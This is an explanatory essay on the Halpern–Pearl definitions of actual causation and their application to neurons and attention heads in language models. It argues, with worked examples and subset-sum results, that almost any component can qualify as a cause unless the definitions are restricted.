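# Why almost any neuron or attention head can count as an actual cause of a network's output, and how to restrict the definition

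## Actual causes, and how a neural network is treated as a causal model

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and an outcome it brought about, such as the dropping of a match and the fire that followed. Philosophers contrast it with general causation, the subject of statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The most influential modern definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Their core idea is that an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the event, possibly after changing or holding fixed some other things in the situation.

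Researchers who study the insides of neural networks ask a question of the same form. When a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they want to know which of its components, such as neurons or attention heads, produced that word. The Halpern–Pearl definitions seem well suited to this question, since an experimenter can inspect and alter every dependency in a network. But the definitions also allow other parts of the network to be altered when testing a component, and a network has an enormous number of such parts. Without further restrictions, nearly every component therefore counts as a cause of nearly any output.

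### Structural causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and a full assignment of values to them is called a context, u. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) covers only acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. In these models, the context determines a unique value for every endogenous variable, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

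Halpern's recurring example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). The context determines whether the lightning strikes and whether the match drops. The equation for the fire is FF = L ∧ MD (L and MD) if the fire needs both, and FF = L ∨ MD (L or MD) if either is enough.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. For example, [L ← 0] replaces the equation for L with L = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. When the fire needs both events, [L ← 0] gives FF = 0, so the lightning is a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. When either event is enough, the same intervention leaves FF = 1 because MD still equals 1, and setting only MD to 0 also leaves FF = 1 because L still equals 1. By the but-for test, then, neither of the two events that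 started the fire is a cause. The presence of several sufficient causes at once is called overdetermination.

The but-for test fails in a different way under preemption, where one cause forestalls another. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, counts preemption as the most notorious difficulty for the simple counterfactual account and cites the backup assassin as a well-known case. In Fischer's version, from *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, a trainee shoots the victim (T = 1). A supervisor is ready to shoot (R = 1) but does so only if the trainee does not, so S = R ∧ ¬T. The victim dies if either shoots, so D = T ∨ S. The actual values are T = 1 and R = 1, so S = 0 and D = 1. If T is set to 0, the supervisor shoots and the victim still dies. The but-for test therefore does not count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death, although the trainee clearly killed the victim.

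Changing or freezing other variables first fixes both failures. If the match had not dropped, whether the forest burned would have depended on the lightning. Andreas and Guenther (2022) write that a contingency that did not occur "reveals a hidden counterfactual dependence". A contingency here is a set of other variables and the values we hold them at while changing the candidate cause.

### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

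The definition has three versions with the same structure. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The symbol ⊨ reads "makes true": the candidate event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing X removes φ. The versions differ here.
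- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. This condition strips out passengers, such as a sneeze that accompanied the dropping of a lit cigarette.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* set out the original version in 2001. One divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and looks for values x′ and w such that

AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

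The values w may be any the variables can take, whether or not they occurred. That alone is too generous, so a second clause tests sufficiency. Writing z for the actual values of Z, it requires that for every subset Z′ of Z

AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

If we return the candidate to its actual value and keep the contingency in place, the outcome must hold, no matter how many of the remaining variables we also reset to their actual values.

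Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case that slips through. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The equation for the death is P = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause. But take the contingency in which B shoots and C does not: the prisoner now dies exactly if A loaded the gun, and AC2(b) raises no objection. The constraints on contingencies were, as Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, put it, "too liberal". The journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, from 2005, tightened them. In this updated version the outcome must survive for every subset W′ of W as well:

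AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

If we impose only half the contingency, stopping C from shooting but leaving B alone, B does not shoot and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. A's loading therefore no longer counts as a cause.

Halpern's modified version of 2015 keeps the formula of AC2(a) but requires w to be the *actual* values of W, so one may freeze other variables but not change them. This makes the sufficiency clause redundant, because with X and W both at their actual values, nothing in the model has changed and φ holds by AC1. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, summarize a cause in this sense as a but-for cause conditional on something that is true. In all three versions, W, w and x′ together determine a witness, the complete altered state in which the candidate has changed, the contingency is in place and the outcome does not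 occur.

The assassins show the difference in practice. Under the updated version, one can establish the trainee's shot as a cause with the contingency R = 0, a supervisor who is not ready. Then [T ← 0, R ← 0] leaves nobody shooting and the victim lives, while T = 1 kills the victim whatever else one resets. Try the mirror image for the supervisor's readiness, with the contingency T = 0. If R = 0 the victim lives, and if R = 1 the supervisor shoots and the victim dies, so AC2(a) holds. The sufficiency clause blocks it. Reset S to its actual value, 0, and the victim lives even with a supervisor who is ready. No other choice of W helps, so R = 1 is not a cause. (Halpern runs the same argument on two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives first.)

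Under the modified version, we can't use the contingency R = 0, because the supervisor *was* ready. We can instead freeze S at 0. If T is then set to 0, the victim lives, so the trainee's shot is a cause. In this witness, the trainee holds fire and the supervisor does nothing despite being ready. Normality orderings, discussed later, address whether a definition should accept such an abnormal witness. The supervisor's readiness is different, because the trainee's shot kills the victim regardless, and freezing other variables can't make the death depend on whether the supervisor was ready.

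The versions of the definition give different causes for the overdetermined fire. Under the original and updated versions, we can set MD to 0. The fire then depends on the lightning, so L = 1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is MD = 1. The modified version doesn't allow us to set MD to 0 in this way. Under it, the only cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1, which is minimal because changing both values prevents the fire but changing only one does not. The lightning and the match are each *part of a cause*.

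Halpern proved that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, because the empty contingency works for each. He also proved that any event that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the original and updated versions. The idea of the second proof is to take a minimal set X₁, …, Xₙ that is a cause under the modified version and move X₂, …, Xₙ into the contingency at their *altered* values. Changing X₁ then removes the outcome. Restoring X₁ must bring the outcome back, since otherwise changing X₂, …, Xₙ would have removed it without changing X₁, and the set would not have been minimal.

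The modified version allows fewer contingencies than the older versions, so it excludes some causes that they accept. Some of these contributed nothing to the outcome, but others are the actions of people who took part. Consider a lamp that lights when at least two of three switches share a position. Switches B and C are at −1 and switch A is at 1, so A contributes nothing. The older versions still count A's position as a cause, because they allow a contingency in which B is moved to 1. Under the modified version, A's position is not even part of a cause, which seems plainly right. But Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, describe a gang whose members shoot the victim together with their leader, on the leader's order. Each shot would have been enough to kill. Since the subordinates' shots follow from the leader's action, only the leader counts as a cause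 under the modified version, a result the reviewers call "morally intolerable". The updated version would include the subordinates, through the contingency in which the leader does nothing and they shoot anyway.

### A language model as a causal model

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, known as MLPs, transform the information at each position. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components read. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the update at layer i as

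xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (the sum of the heads' outputs) + (the MLP's output).

These are structural equations, and they are acyclic because no component reads from a later layer. Each component is an endogenous variable whose value is its activation, a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head. The prompt is the context. The forward pass, which computes scores from the prompt with the trained weights held fixed, supplies the equations. The outcome must be a yes-or-no fact about the output, and a convenient choice is the sign of a difference between two scores. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines the margin m = logit(c) − logit(w), where c is the correct token and w a competitor. For a riddle about *The Lion King*, c might be "Scar" and w "Simba". The outcome is then m > 0. For "Scar" to be the top next token is a stronger condition, since it requires a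 positive margin over every other token.

A neural network is an unusually good causal model because its equations are known exactly, whereas anyone modeling a forest fire has to guess at them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes networks as *complete* causal graphs for this reason. But a neuron's activation could be any number the hardware can represent, so it has far more alternatives to consider than a variable like lightning, which either strikes or doesn't.

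Interpretability researchers routinely intervene on these variables. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed or sampled value. The simplest kind, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes zero ablation of a set S of components as do(S ← 0), which is the causal-model literature's intervention in different notation. Other experimenters use the component's mean activation or its value on another prompt, and the choice matters a good deal. Activation patching is a controlled way of using the value from another prompt. In Mueller's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The managers" and records one component's activation, then runs it on "The manager" with the recorded activation replacing the component's own, and measures how far the scores shift from "is" towards "are".

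These experiments differ in which contingency they use in AC2. Ablating a single component and checking whether the outcome survives is the but-for test, with an empty contingency. If the experimenter also freezes other components at the activations they had in the unaltered run, the contingency is one the modified definition allows. If the experimenter instead ablates those other components or patches in values they did not have in that run, only the original and updated definitions allow the contingency.

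### What changing one component at a time misses

Most interpretability methods stay close to the but-for test, and Mueller argues that they miss the same causes it does. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ both feed a component B. Either alone raises B's activation almost to the level b, which is enough to produce the behaviour. Together they raise it only slightly further, because B's response levels off. Ablating either neuron alone therefore barely changes B's activation, so a search that tests one neuron at a time finds neither, although the behaviour depends on the pair. Mueller expects such cases to be common, because a layer contains many neurons with similar effects and engineers can prune or compress trained models with little loss.

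Mueller argues that researchers still end up with a yes or no for each component, because they apply a threshold to decide which components belong in the explanation. This applies even if effects in a network come in degrees, so that a redundant component has some small effect.

Mueller also discusses preemption. Some attention heads are nearly inactive until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally perform a task, and then they compensate for the loss. Mueller holds that ablating one head at a time would find the primary head and miss only the backup, but this can be true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, ablating the primary head doesn't change the output, so the primary head also fails the but-for test, as the trainee does.

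*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three primary heads help write the correct name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score that measures one component at a time in the intact network. Its method instead compares each head's ablation effect before and after the primary heads are removed. This ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best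 intact-network score tested.

Preemption is well established, but Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown *simultaneous* overdetermination, the forest-fire pattern, in a large language model. Redundancy in a loose sense was common, but when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add, so each component's effect can be measured. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but it treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing, whereas Mueller distinguishes them.

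Later work has partly closed the gap. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates, according to how a receiving component combines its inputs. Corrupting one input at a time cannot reveal a complete OR gate, because the other input keeps the gate active, but starting from a corrupted run and restoring one input at a time can. They classed as OR the connections that only the restoring method found, and removing any single one of these hardly changed the output. That result follows partly from the selection, because the corrupting method had already missed those connections. Stronger evidence is that the OR gates almost always joined components with the same known function. However, the ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the OR gates did, roughly as Mueller's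 caveat would suggest.

Chen, Jin and colleagues report the clearest numbers, also from GPT-2 and the two-names task. They isolated three connections running from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. With everything else intact, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so the model ranked the wrong name above the right one on most prompts. They argue that the alternatives are active during normal operation, rather than backups that activate only after a failure. The removals alone can't show this, because dormant backups would produce the same figures.

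Their main result is weaker evidence than it looks for a case like the lightning and the match, where either cause would be enough without the other. They found two subnetworks that each perform the task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. Each has more than 1,100 connections, and they share only 96. But when they removed the first subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although nearly all of the second was still in place.

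*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the connections that carry a model's handling of animate and inanimate nouns, then using the same discovery method to look for a backup. The search found no strong, compact backup, though it could have missed a large, diffuse one.

Yavuz's experiment suggests that the dispute over true redundancy matters less for actual causation than it might seem. He took two-step questions like the Lion King riddle, selected twelve influential neurons for each, and overwrote all 4,096 subsets of them with activations from the question's first step. In 28 cases across three small models, overwriting all twelve reversed the margin, so that the model favoured the intermediate answer ("Simba") over the correct one ("Scar"). In 20 of those 28, no single neuron among the twelve could reverse it alone, and the smallest sufficient subset ranged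 from two neurons to eight. The effects were still largely additive, as Mueller supposed, but additive effects are enough to defeat the but-for test when the outcome is a yes-or-no fact. If ten components each add 1 to a margin and everything else contributes −5.5, the margin is 4.5. Ablating any one component lowers the margin to 3.5, so each component affects the score but none is a but-for cause of the answer. The answer changes only when five are ablated.

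An account of actual causes in a network therefore needs contingencies, whichever kind of redundancy is more common, and the experiments already use them. When Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and froze the backups they had identified at their original activations, the margin fell sharply. The modified definition treats the assassins the same way, holding the supervisor at "does not shoot". The three connections in GPT-2 are more like the forest fire. On most prompts the answer survives the loss of any one but not the loss of any two. Unless freezing some other part of the model makes one of them decisive alone, each pair is a minimal set. Each connection is then part of a cause under the modified definition and, by Halpern's theorem, a cause by itself under the other two. Brute force can find such sets among twelve neurons, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone form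 about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

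## Why almost every component can qualify as a cause

Mueller objected that ablating one component at a time finds too few causes. A definition that allows contingencies has the opposite problem and finds too many, as an example with five attention heads shows. Suppose that on some prompt, heads A, B, C, D and E contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1 to a total. The model outputs "yes" when the total exceeds 6.05. Here the total is 10.1, so the output is "yes". An ablated head contributes 0. The heads are all in the same layer, so altering one doesn't change the others' contributions.

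Real attention heads also add their outputs together. Those outputs are vectors, and the numbers here stand for how far each vector points towards "yes".

Getting a "no" requires removing at least 4.05. Ablating A removes only 4, so no head is a but-for cause under ablation. Some combinations of heads reach 4.05, and six of them are minimal sets.

| Heads ablated | Amount removed | Total left |
|---|---|---|
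| A, B | 7 | 3.1 |
| A, C | 6 | 4.1 |
| A, D | 5 | 5.1 |
| A, E | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| B, C | 5 | 5.1 |
| B, D, E | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Every head appears in the table. E supplies about one hundredth of the total and belongs to two minimal sets, the same number as C, which contributes twenty times as much. Most people would say that A and B produced most of the total and E almost none. E still qualifies under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, for different reasons depending on which values the heads may take.

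### Free values for the candidate

AC2 requires some alternative value x′ of the candidate, but none of the three versions restricts which one. Halpern's 2015 modification tightened the conditions on the contingency but not on x′, which can still be anything in the variable's range in Halpern and Pass's 2025 restatement. This freedom is harmless for a two-valued event such as lightning, which has only one alternative value, but a head's contribution could be any real number. If an experimenter lowers E's contribution from 0.1 to −3.95 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 6.05, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the output becomes "no". E is therefore a but-for cause, which counts as a cause under all three versions.

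The strictness of the modified definition doesn't help here. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts this definition partly because it avoids known problems with "spurious causes". It does so by restricting the contingency, which doesn't affect E because E needs no contingency.

A component can qualify as a cause of an output even if its contribution counted against that output. Suppose we add a head F that contributes −1, so that the total is 9.1 and the output is still "yes". If F had contributed −4.05, the total would have been 6.05 and the output "no". F's actual value is therefore a but-for cause of the "yes", even though it lowered the total.

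Which neurons qualify also depends on the range of their activations, which is limited in many networks. A ReLU neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its activation can't be negative. If the five heads were ReLU neurons with positive outgoing weights, none of them could go below 0, so none would be a but-for cause. But a neuron with a negative outgoing weight lowers the total when it is active. Suppose one such neuron has a weight of −0.5 and is inactive on this prompt. At an activation of 8.1, it would have subtracted 4.05 and the output would have been "no". Its inactivity is therefore a but-for cause of "yes", and so is the inactivity of every other neuron that could have fired strongly enough to bring the total below the threshold. This result is rather perverse, because the test counts an inactive neuron as a cause while excluding the neuron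 that supplied 4 of the 10.1.

People accept some omissions as causes, such as a neighbour's failure to water the plants, but they usually have a reason to expect the missing action. AC1 to AC3 do not require such a reason.

### Free values for the other heads

Even if every head is limited to two possible values, its actual contribution and zero, E still counts as a cause under the original and updated definitions. With this restriction, no single head can change the output on its own, but both definitions allow the experimenter to alter the other heads first.

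Suppose we set A to 0. The remaining heads then total 6.1, barely above the threshold. Ablating E as well lowers the total to 6.0 and changes the output to "no", which satisfies AC2(a). The sufficiency clause, AC2(b), requires the output to return to "yes" when E is restored, with A still at 0 and any of the other heads reset to their actual values. B, C and D already have their actual values, so restoring E brings the total back to 6.1 and the clause holds. Under the updated version, we also check what happens if only part of the contingency is imposed. Here the only smaller part is no contingency at all, which gives a total of 10.1, so the output is still "yes".

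In general, we can make a candidate head pivotal by lowering other heads until the total exceeds the threshold by less than the candidate contributes. Because this contingency only lowers heads, imposing part of it leaves the total higher than imposing all of it, so the sufficiency clauses hold automatically.

AC2(b) does exclude some heads, such as F. F contributes −1, so ablating it raises the total by 1 and restoring it lowers the total again. If the output is "no" with F ablated, it is still "no" when F is restored, and AC2(b) fails. When the heads' contributions are added together and the only alternative value for each is zero, AC2(b) therefore limits causes to heads that favoured the outcome, but it sets no minimum for how much they favoured it.

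If the experimenter can only ablate heads, a very small head can still fail to qualify as a cause. Suppose a head G that contributes 0.001 replaces F. G is pivotal only if the experimenter removes at least 4.05 but less than 4.051 from the other heads, and no combination of A to E adds up to an amount in that range. The nearest totals are 4 and 4.1. But if the contingency may set A to any value, the experimenter can lower A from 4 to −0.0505, which leaves a total of 6.0505 with G and 6.0495 without it. Being able to set one head to any value is enough to make any supporter pivotal, however small its contribution.

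The newer definition in *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also counts E as a cause. It allows a contingency to set variables to values that did not occur, but only if the change in the candidate leaves those variables unaffected. It also requires the candidate and the contingency to be minimal *together*. This second condition excludes the loader of the unfired gun, because stopping C from shooting saves the prisoner without any change to A or B. It does not exclude E in the five-head example. If each head has two values, setting head A to 0 is not enough by itself to change the output, so A and E are minimal together and E is a cause. If the heads have a wider range, lowering A to −0.05 would change the output by itself, which rules out that contingency. But lowering E to −3.95 would also change the output by itself, so E qualifies without a contingency.

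### Membership of a minimal set

When the two restrictions are combined, no single head is a cause. Each head can only take its actual value or zero, and the modified definition doesn't let an experimenter change other heads as a contingency. The experimenter can freeze other heads at their actual values, but this has no effect because these heads don't respond to one another.

However, A = 4 and E = 0.1 together are a cause of "yes", because zeroing both removes it and zeroing either alone does not. The same holds for every row of the table, so there are six causes under the modified definition, and E is part of two of them. Halpern gives no grounds for dismissing parts of causes, since he remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. In the forest fire example, the lightning is only part of a cause.

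Restricting the alternative values has therefore changed how heads count as causes without reducing the number that count. When E could drop to −3.95, it was a cause by itself, so the pair of A and E failed the minimality condition AC3. When zero is the only alternative, E is no longer a cause by itself, the pair becomes minimal, and E counts as part of that pair.

When the heads' contributions add up and all favour the outcome, the heads that belong to minimal sets are the same ones that become pivotal after some group of other heads is ablated. If ablating a group W makes E pivotal, then ablating W and E together removes the outcome, while ablating W alone does not, so any minimal set within that combination must contain E. The converse follows from Halpern's theorem that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the older ones. G, which contributes 0.001, therefore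 belongs to no minimal set in this small example.

When variables interact, a member of a minimal set may have contributed nothing. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee although the assassin has decided against using the poison, so there is nothing to neutralize. If the assassin had poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard had done nothing, the victim would have died, but changing either action alone leaves him alive. The antidote and the assassin's restraint are therefore a minimal set, and the bodyguard is part of a cause of the survival. The same structure arises when a head would suppress a wrong answer but no other component is promoting that answer. Halpern finds the verdict "not so unreasonable" but concedes that intuitions may differ, and he uses normality to exclude it.

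### From five heads to fifty

G was not in any minimal set because five heads have only 32 combinations, and none of them removed an amount that fell within the 0.001-wide gap. A larger network has many more combinations, while the gap stays the same size.

Suppose a candidate contributes 0.001, like G, and has 50 companions whose contributions are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, for a total of about 25. Suppose also that the output changes once an experimenter has removed 12.5. If some group of companions adds up to at least 12.499 but less than 12.5, adding the candidate brings the group to the threshold. The combined set is minimal as long as every companion in it contributes more than 0.001, because leaving any of them out brings the amount removed back below 12.5.

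How many such groups are there? Choose one at random by tossing a coin for each companion. The amount that a companion adds to the removal is 0 half the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/4 and the mean of its square is 1/6, so its variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48. For all 50 companions, the amount removed has a mean of 12.5, a variance of 5.21 and a standard deviation of 2.28. A sum of many independent amounts roughly follows a normal distribution, whose density at the centre is 1/(2.28 × √(2π)), or about 0.175. The chance of landing in a gap 0.001 wide is thus about 0.000175. There are 2⁵⁰ possible groups, which gives

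1.13 × 10¹⁵ × 0.000175 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹.

A component that supplies one part in 25,000 of the total thus completes about 200 billion minimal sets. This figure is an average over possible draws of the contributions, but it depends little on the draw. If the 50 contributions are fixed and total exactly 25, the same method gives about 220 billion.

Placing the threshold halfway helps, since most groups remove about half the total. Yet if a removal of only 5 were enough to change the output, hundreds of millions of minimal sets would still contain the candidate. The candidate can also be far smaller. With n companions and the threshold at the halfway point, a component that contributes c completes about

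2ⁿ × c / (0.81 × √n)

minimal sets, as long as c is small. With 50 companions, a contribution of 10⁻¹⁴ still completes about two. Each added companion nearly doubles the count, so the smallest contribution that qualifies roughly halves. If the 144 heads of GPT-2 small behaved this way, a head could contribute about 10⁻⁴² and still expect to complete one set. Computer arithmetic would rule it out long before that. The usual 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, and adding 10⁻⁴² to a total of 30 changes none of them.

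### Subset sums and lottery tickets

A large expected count makes it very likely, but doesn't prove, that at least one suitable group exists. The proof comes from a well-studied problem called random subset sum. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale et al., 2024) informally describes the problem as finding how many random numbers are needed so that, for any target between −1 and 1, some subset of them adds up to within ε of it.

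It takes surprisingly few components for some subset of them to sum to nearly any given target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) relies on a theorem about this that Lueker published in 1998. If n numbers are drawn uniformly at random from between −1 and 1, and n is at least C × log(2/min(ε, δ)) for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset. Hitting a target with a single number takes on the order of 1/ε draws. With subsets, making the error a thousand times smaller takes only a fixed number of extra draws. For a candidate cause, the target is an amount just short of the required removal, and the permitted error is a little under half of the candidate's contribution.

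Lueker's result uses numbers of both signs, but the companions' contributions all have the same sign. To apply the result, we can sort the companions into pairs and ablate exactly one of each pair. Switching which member of a pair is ablated changes the amount removed by the difference between their contributions, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Choosing which pairs to switch is therefore a subset-sum problem with numbers of both signs. Pensia and colleagues note that Lueker's result extends to any distribution with an evenly spread part centred on zero, and these differences have such a distribution. So a suitable set exists with high probability if there are enough pairs and the starting choice already removes close to the required amount.

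No known method finds the set quickly in every case, because subset sum is NP-hard. But the definition requires only that a minimal set exists, so a component can be part of a cause even if nobody can identify the other components in it.

Pensia and colleagues use the theorem to prove a much stronger claim about deletions. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random, untrained weights already contains subnetworks that perform as well as a trained one, so deleting the rest can substitute for training. They cite an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues in which a randomly weighted image classifier, Wide ResNet-50, matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 after suitable deletions. For plain ReLU networks, they prove that a random network can, with high probability, be cut down to approximate any target network with weight matrices of bounded size, on every input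 of length at most 1. It is enough for the random network to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's width, its depth and the required accuracy.

The construction replaces one weight at a time. To approximate a weight w, it takes many random paths that multiply the input by a₁, a₂, … and deletes all but a subset whose multipliers add up to nearly w. Because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, the construction splits wx into ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx) and approximates each term separately. Repeating this for every weight in every layer approximates the target network.

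This suggests that a contingency made only of deletions can give a large network almost any behaviour, including one in which a chosen component decides the output. To make the component decisive, we can leave it and its inputs intact and delete other parts of the network until the total without it is just below the threshold. The theorem is stronger than necessary, because its approximation holds for a whole range of inputs at once, while a claim of actual causation concerns only a single prompt.

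Three gaps remain between the theorem and an experiment on a language model. The theorem assumes that weights are drawn independently at random, which is not true of trained weights. It also covers deleting individual weights rather than whole neurons, as Pensia and colleagues stress. The two are equivalent in the single-weight construction, where each hidden neuron has one input and one output, but in a full network, someone who may only ablate whole heads has far fewer options. Finally, the theorem describes the network only after all the deletions. The updated definition also requires the outcome to persist when an experimenter makes only some of them, and the proof does not ensure this.

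Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the result to attention in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. They prove that a random attention layer contains, with high probability, a subnetwork close to any target attention layer with the same input size, if the vectors inside each head have enough entries. The required number of entries is proportional to the input size times a logarithmic factor. A head compares words using the product of two weight matrices, and the proof treats that product as a single matrix to approximate, so the subset-sum argument applies again. In their simulations, the error shrank exponentially as the number of entries grew. They also extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only those without normalization layers. The subnetworks are again formed by deleting weights inside the heads.

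### Voters who cause the result they opposed

Critics of the Halpern–Pearl definitions found the same permissiveness in elections before anyone applied the definitions to the insides of networks. In an example from Livengood (2013), which Halpern discusses, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The original and updated definitions count all 17 of A's supporters as causes of the victory and neither of B's, which seems fair even though no single vote changed the outcome. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and receives no votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory. They qualify because of a hypothetical case in which eight of A's supporters switch to C, making the count 9–2–8 for A, B and C. In that case, A wins if both of B's voters stay with B, but ties with C at nine if one of them switches to C.

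The modified definition handles this case well. Moving eight of A's supporters to B makes the count 9–10, and moving seven leaves A ahead, so each minimal set consists of eight votes for A and none for B.

A second example, from Glymour and colleagues (2010), is a harder case for the modified definition. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four all vote against the first, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. Under the older definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the third person's vote to stay. If the second person had also voted to stay, the last four would all have voted against the first, and the first one's choice, the round-up, would still have won.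 But if the third person had then voted for the round-up, the majority would have decided to stay. The round-up therefore depends on the third person's vote to stay in that contingency.

Halpern reports that under the modified definition only the first person's vote is a cause. This is right for single votes. But if the second and third people both change their votes, the first two people no longer agree, the last four don't agree either, and a majority of three chooses to stay. Changing either vote alone still leads to the round-up, so the two votes are a minimal set, and the third person's vote against the round-up is part of a cause of it. The same is true of the fourth and fifth people's votes.

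In a simple sum where ablation is the only alteration, E is part of a cause in much the same way that each of 17 supporters helped to elect A. This is true, but researchers learn very little from it when thousands of components share the same status. When components interact, as they do in a network with several layers, the verdict can also be wrong, because minimal sets can include components that pushed against the output.

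Halpern's remedy for the ranch example is to add variables that record which of the three rules decided the vote. An analyst can then hold "the last four did not agree against the first" at its actual value while changing the second person's vote. The majority now decides to stay, so the second vote is a cause by itself. The pair is therefore no longer minimal, and the three opponents no longer count as causes. A network already has many intermediate variables, and a component that responds to agreement between earlier components could serve the same purpose. But the remedy works on the ranch because somebody knew the three rules beforehand, and a researcher studying a network is still trying to find the corresponding rules.

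### Where the claim stops

Some components have no path to the output, so they cannot count as causes under any version of the definition. One example is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. If researchers treat each position in the text separately, the last layer's heads at earlier positions are another example, because what they write there never reaches the prediction at the final position.

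Bounded activations rule out some of the extreme values that made E a but-for cause. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the text, so with those vectors fixed, its output can't move arbitrarily far unless an experimenter overwrites it. Suppose no head in the example can contribute less than −1. Moving A to −1 removes 5, which is still enough to change the output, but no other head can change it alone. Moving E to −1 removes only 1.1. E still qualifies as a cause because it belongs to a minimal set with C. Moving both to −1 removes 3 + 1.1 = 4.1, which is enough to change the output, and neither move is enough alone. All the remaining heads also belong to some minimal set.

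Most transformers have normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads from it. Contributions then no longer simply add, because removing one head changes the scale of all the others, so the count of 2 × 10¹¹ no longer applies. If the five contributions were all that the stream contained, and the output were "yes" whenever the rescaled total passed half the standard size, ablating any four heads would change nothing, because the layer would scale up whichever head was left, even E. The only minimal set would be all five heads, so every head would still be part of a cause. Rescaling also doesn't stop a head from qualifying when the definition lets the candidate's output take any value, since a large enough output from one head dominates the stream at any scale.

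In a network with several layers, AC2(b) excludes more than it did among five heads side by side. Suppose a backup head H, in a later layer, contributes 4 if A is ablated and nothing otherwise, but only while an earlier neuron N is active. N feeds only into H. With A and B ablated, the total is 7.1 if N is active and 3.1 if it is not, so N satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) then resets H to its actual value, 0, which brings the total to 3.1 even with N active, so N fails. N also fails under every other contingency, because switching N off sets H to 0, and resetting H to 0 therefore always recreates the state in which the outcome failed. AC2(b) thus excludes any component whose whole influence runs through something inactive on the actual run.

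That protection depends on H being exactly inactive. If N's activity makes H contribute even 0.05 on the ordinary run, lowering B from 3 to −1.07 leaves a total of 6.08 with N and 6.03 without it, and N becomes a cause. Mueller describes backup heads as nearly inactive, so the protection would not cover them. It is more useful for paths through ReLU neurons, which can output exactly zero. Even on those paths, it only rules out causes that depend on a contingency. If pushing N's own activation far enough would change the output, N is a but-for cause, and AC2(b) cannot exclude it because no contingency is needed.

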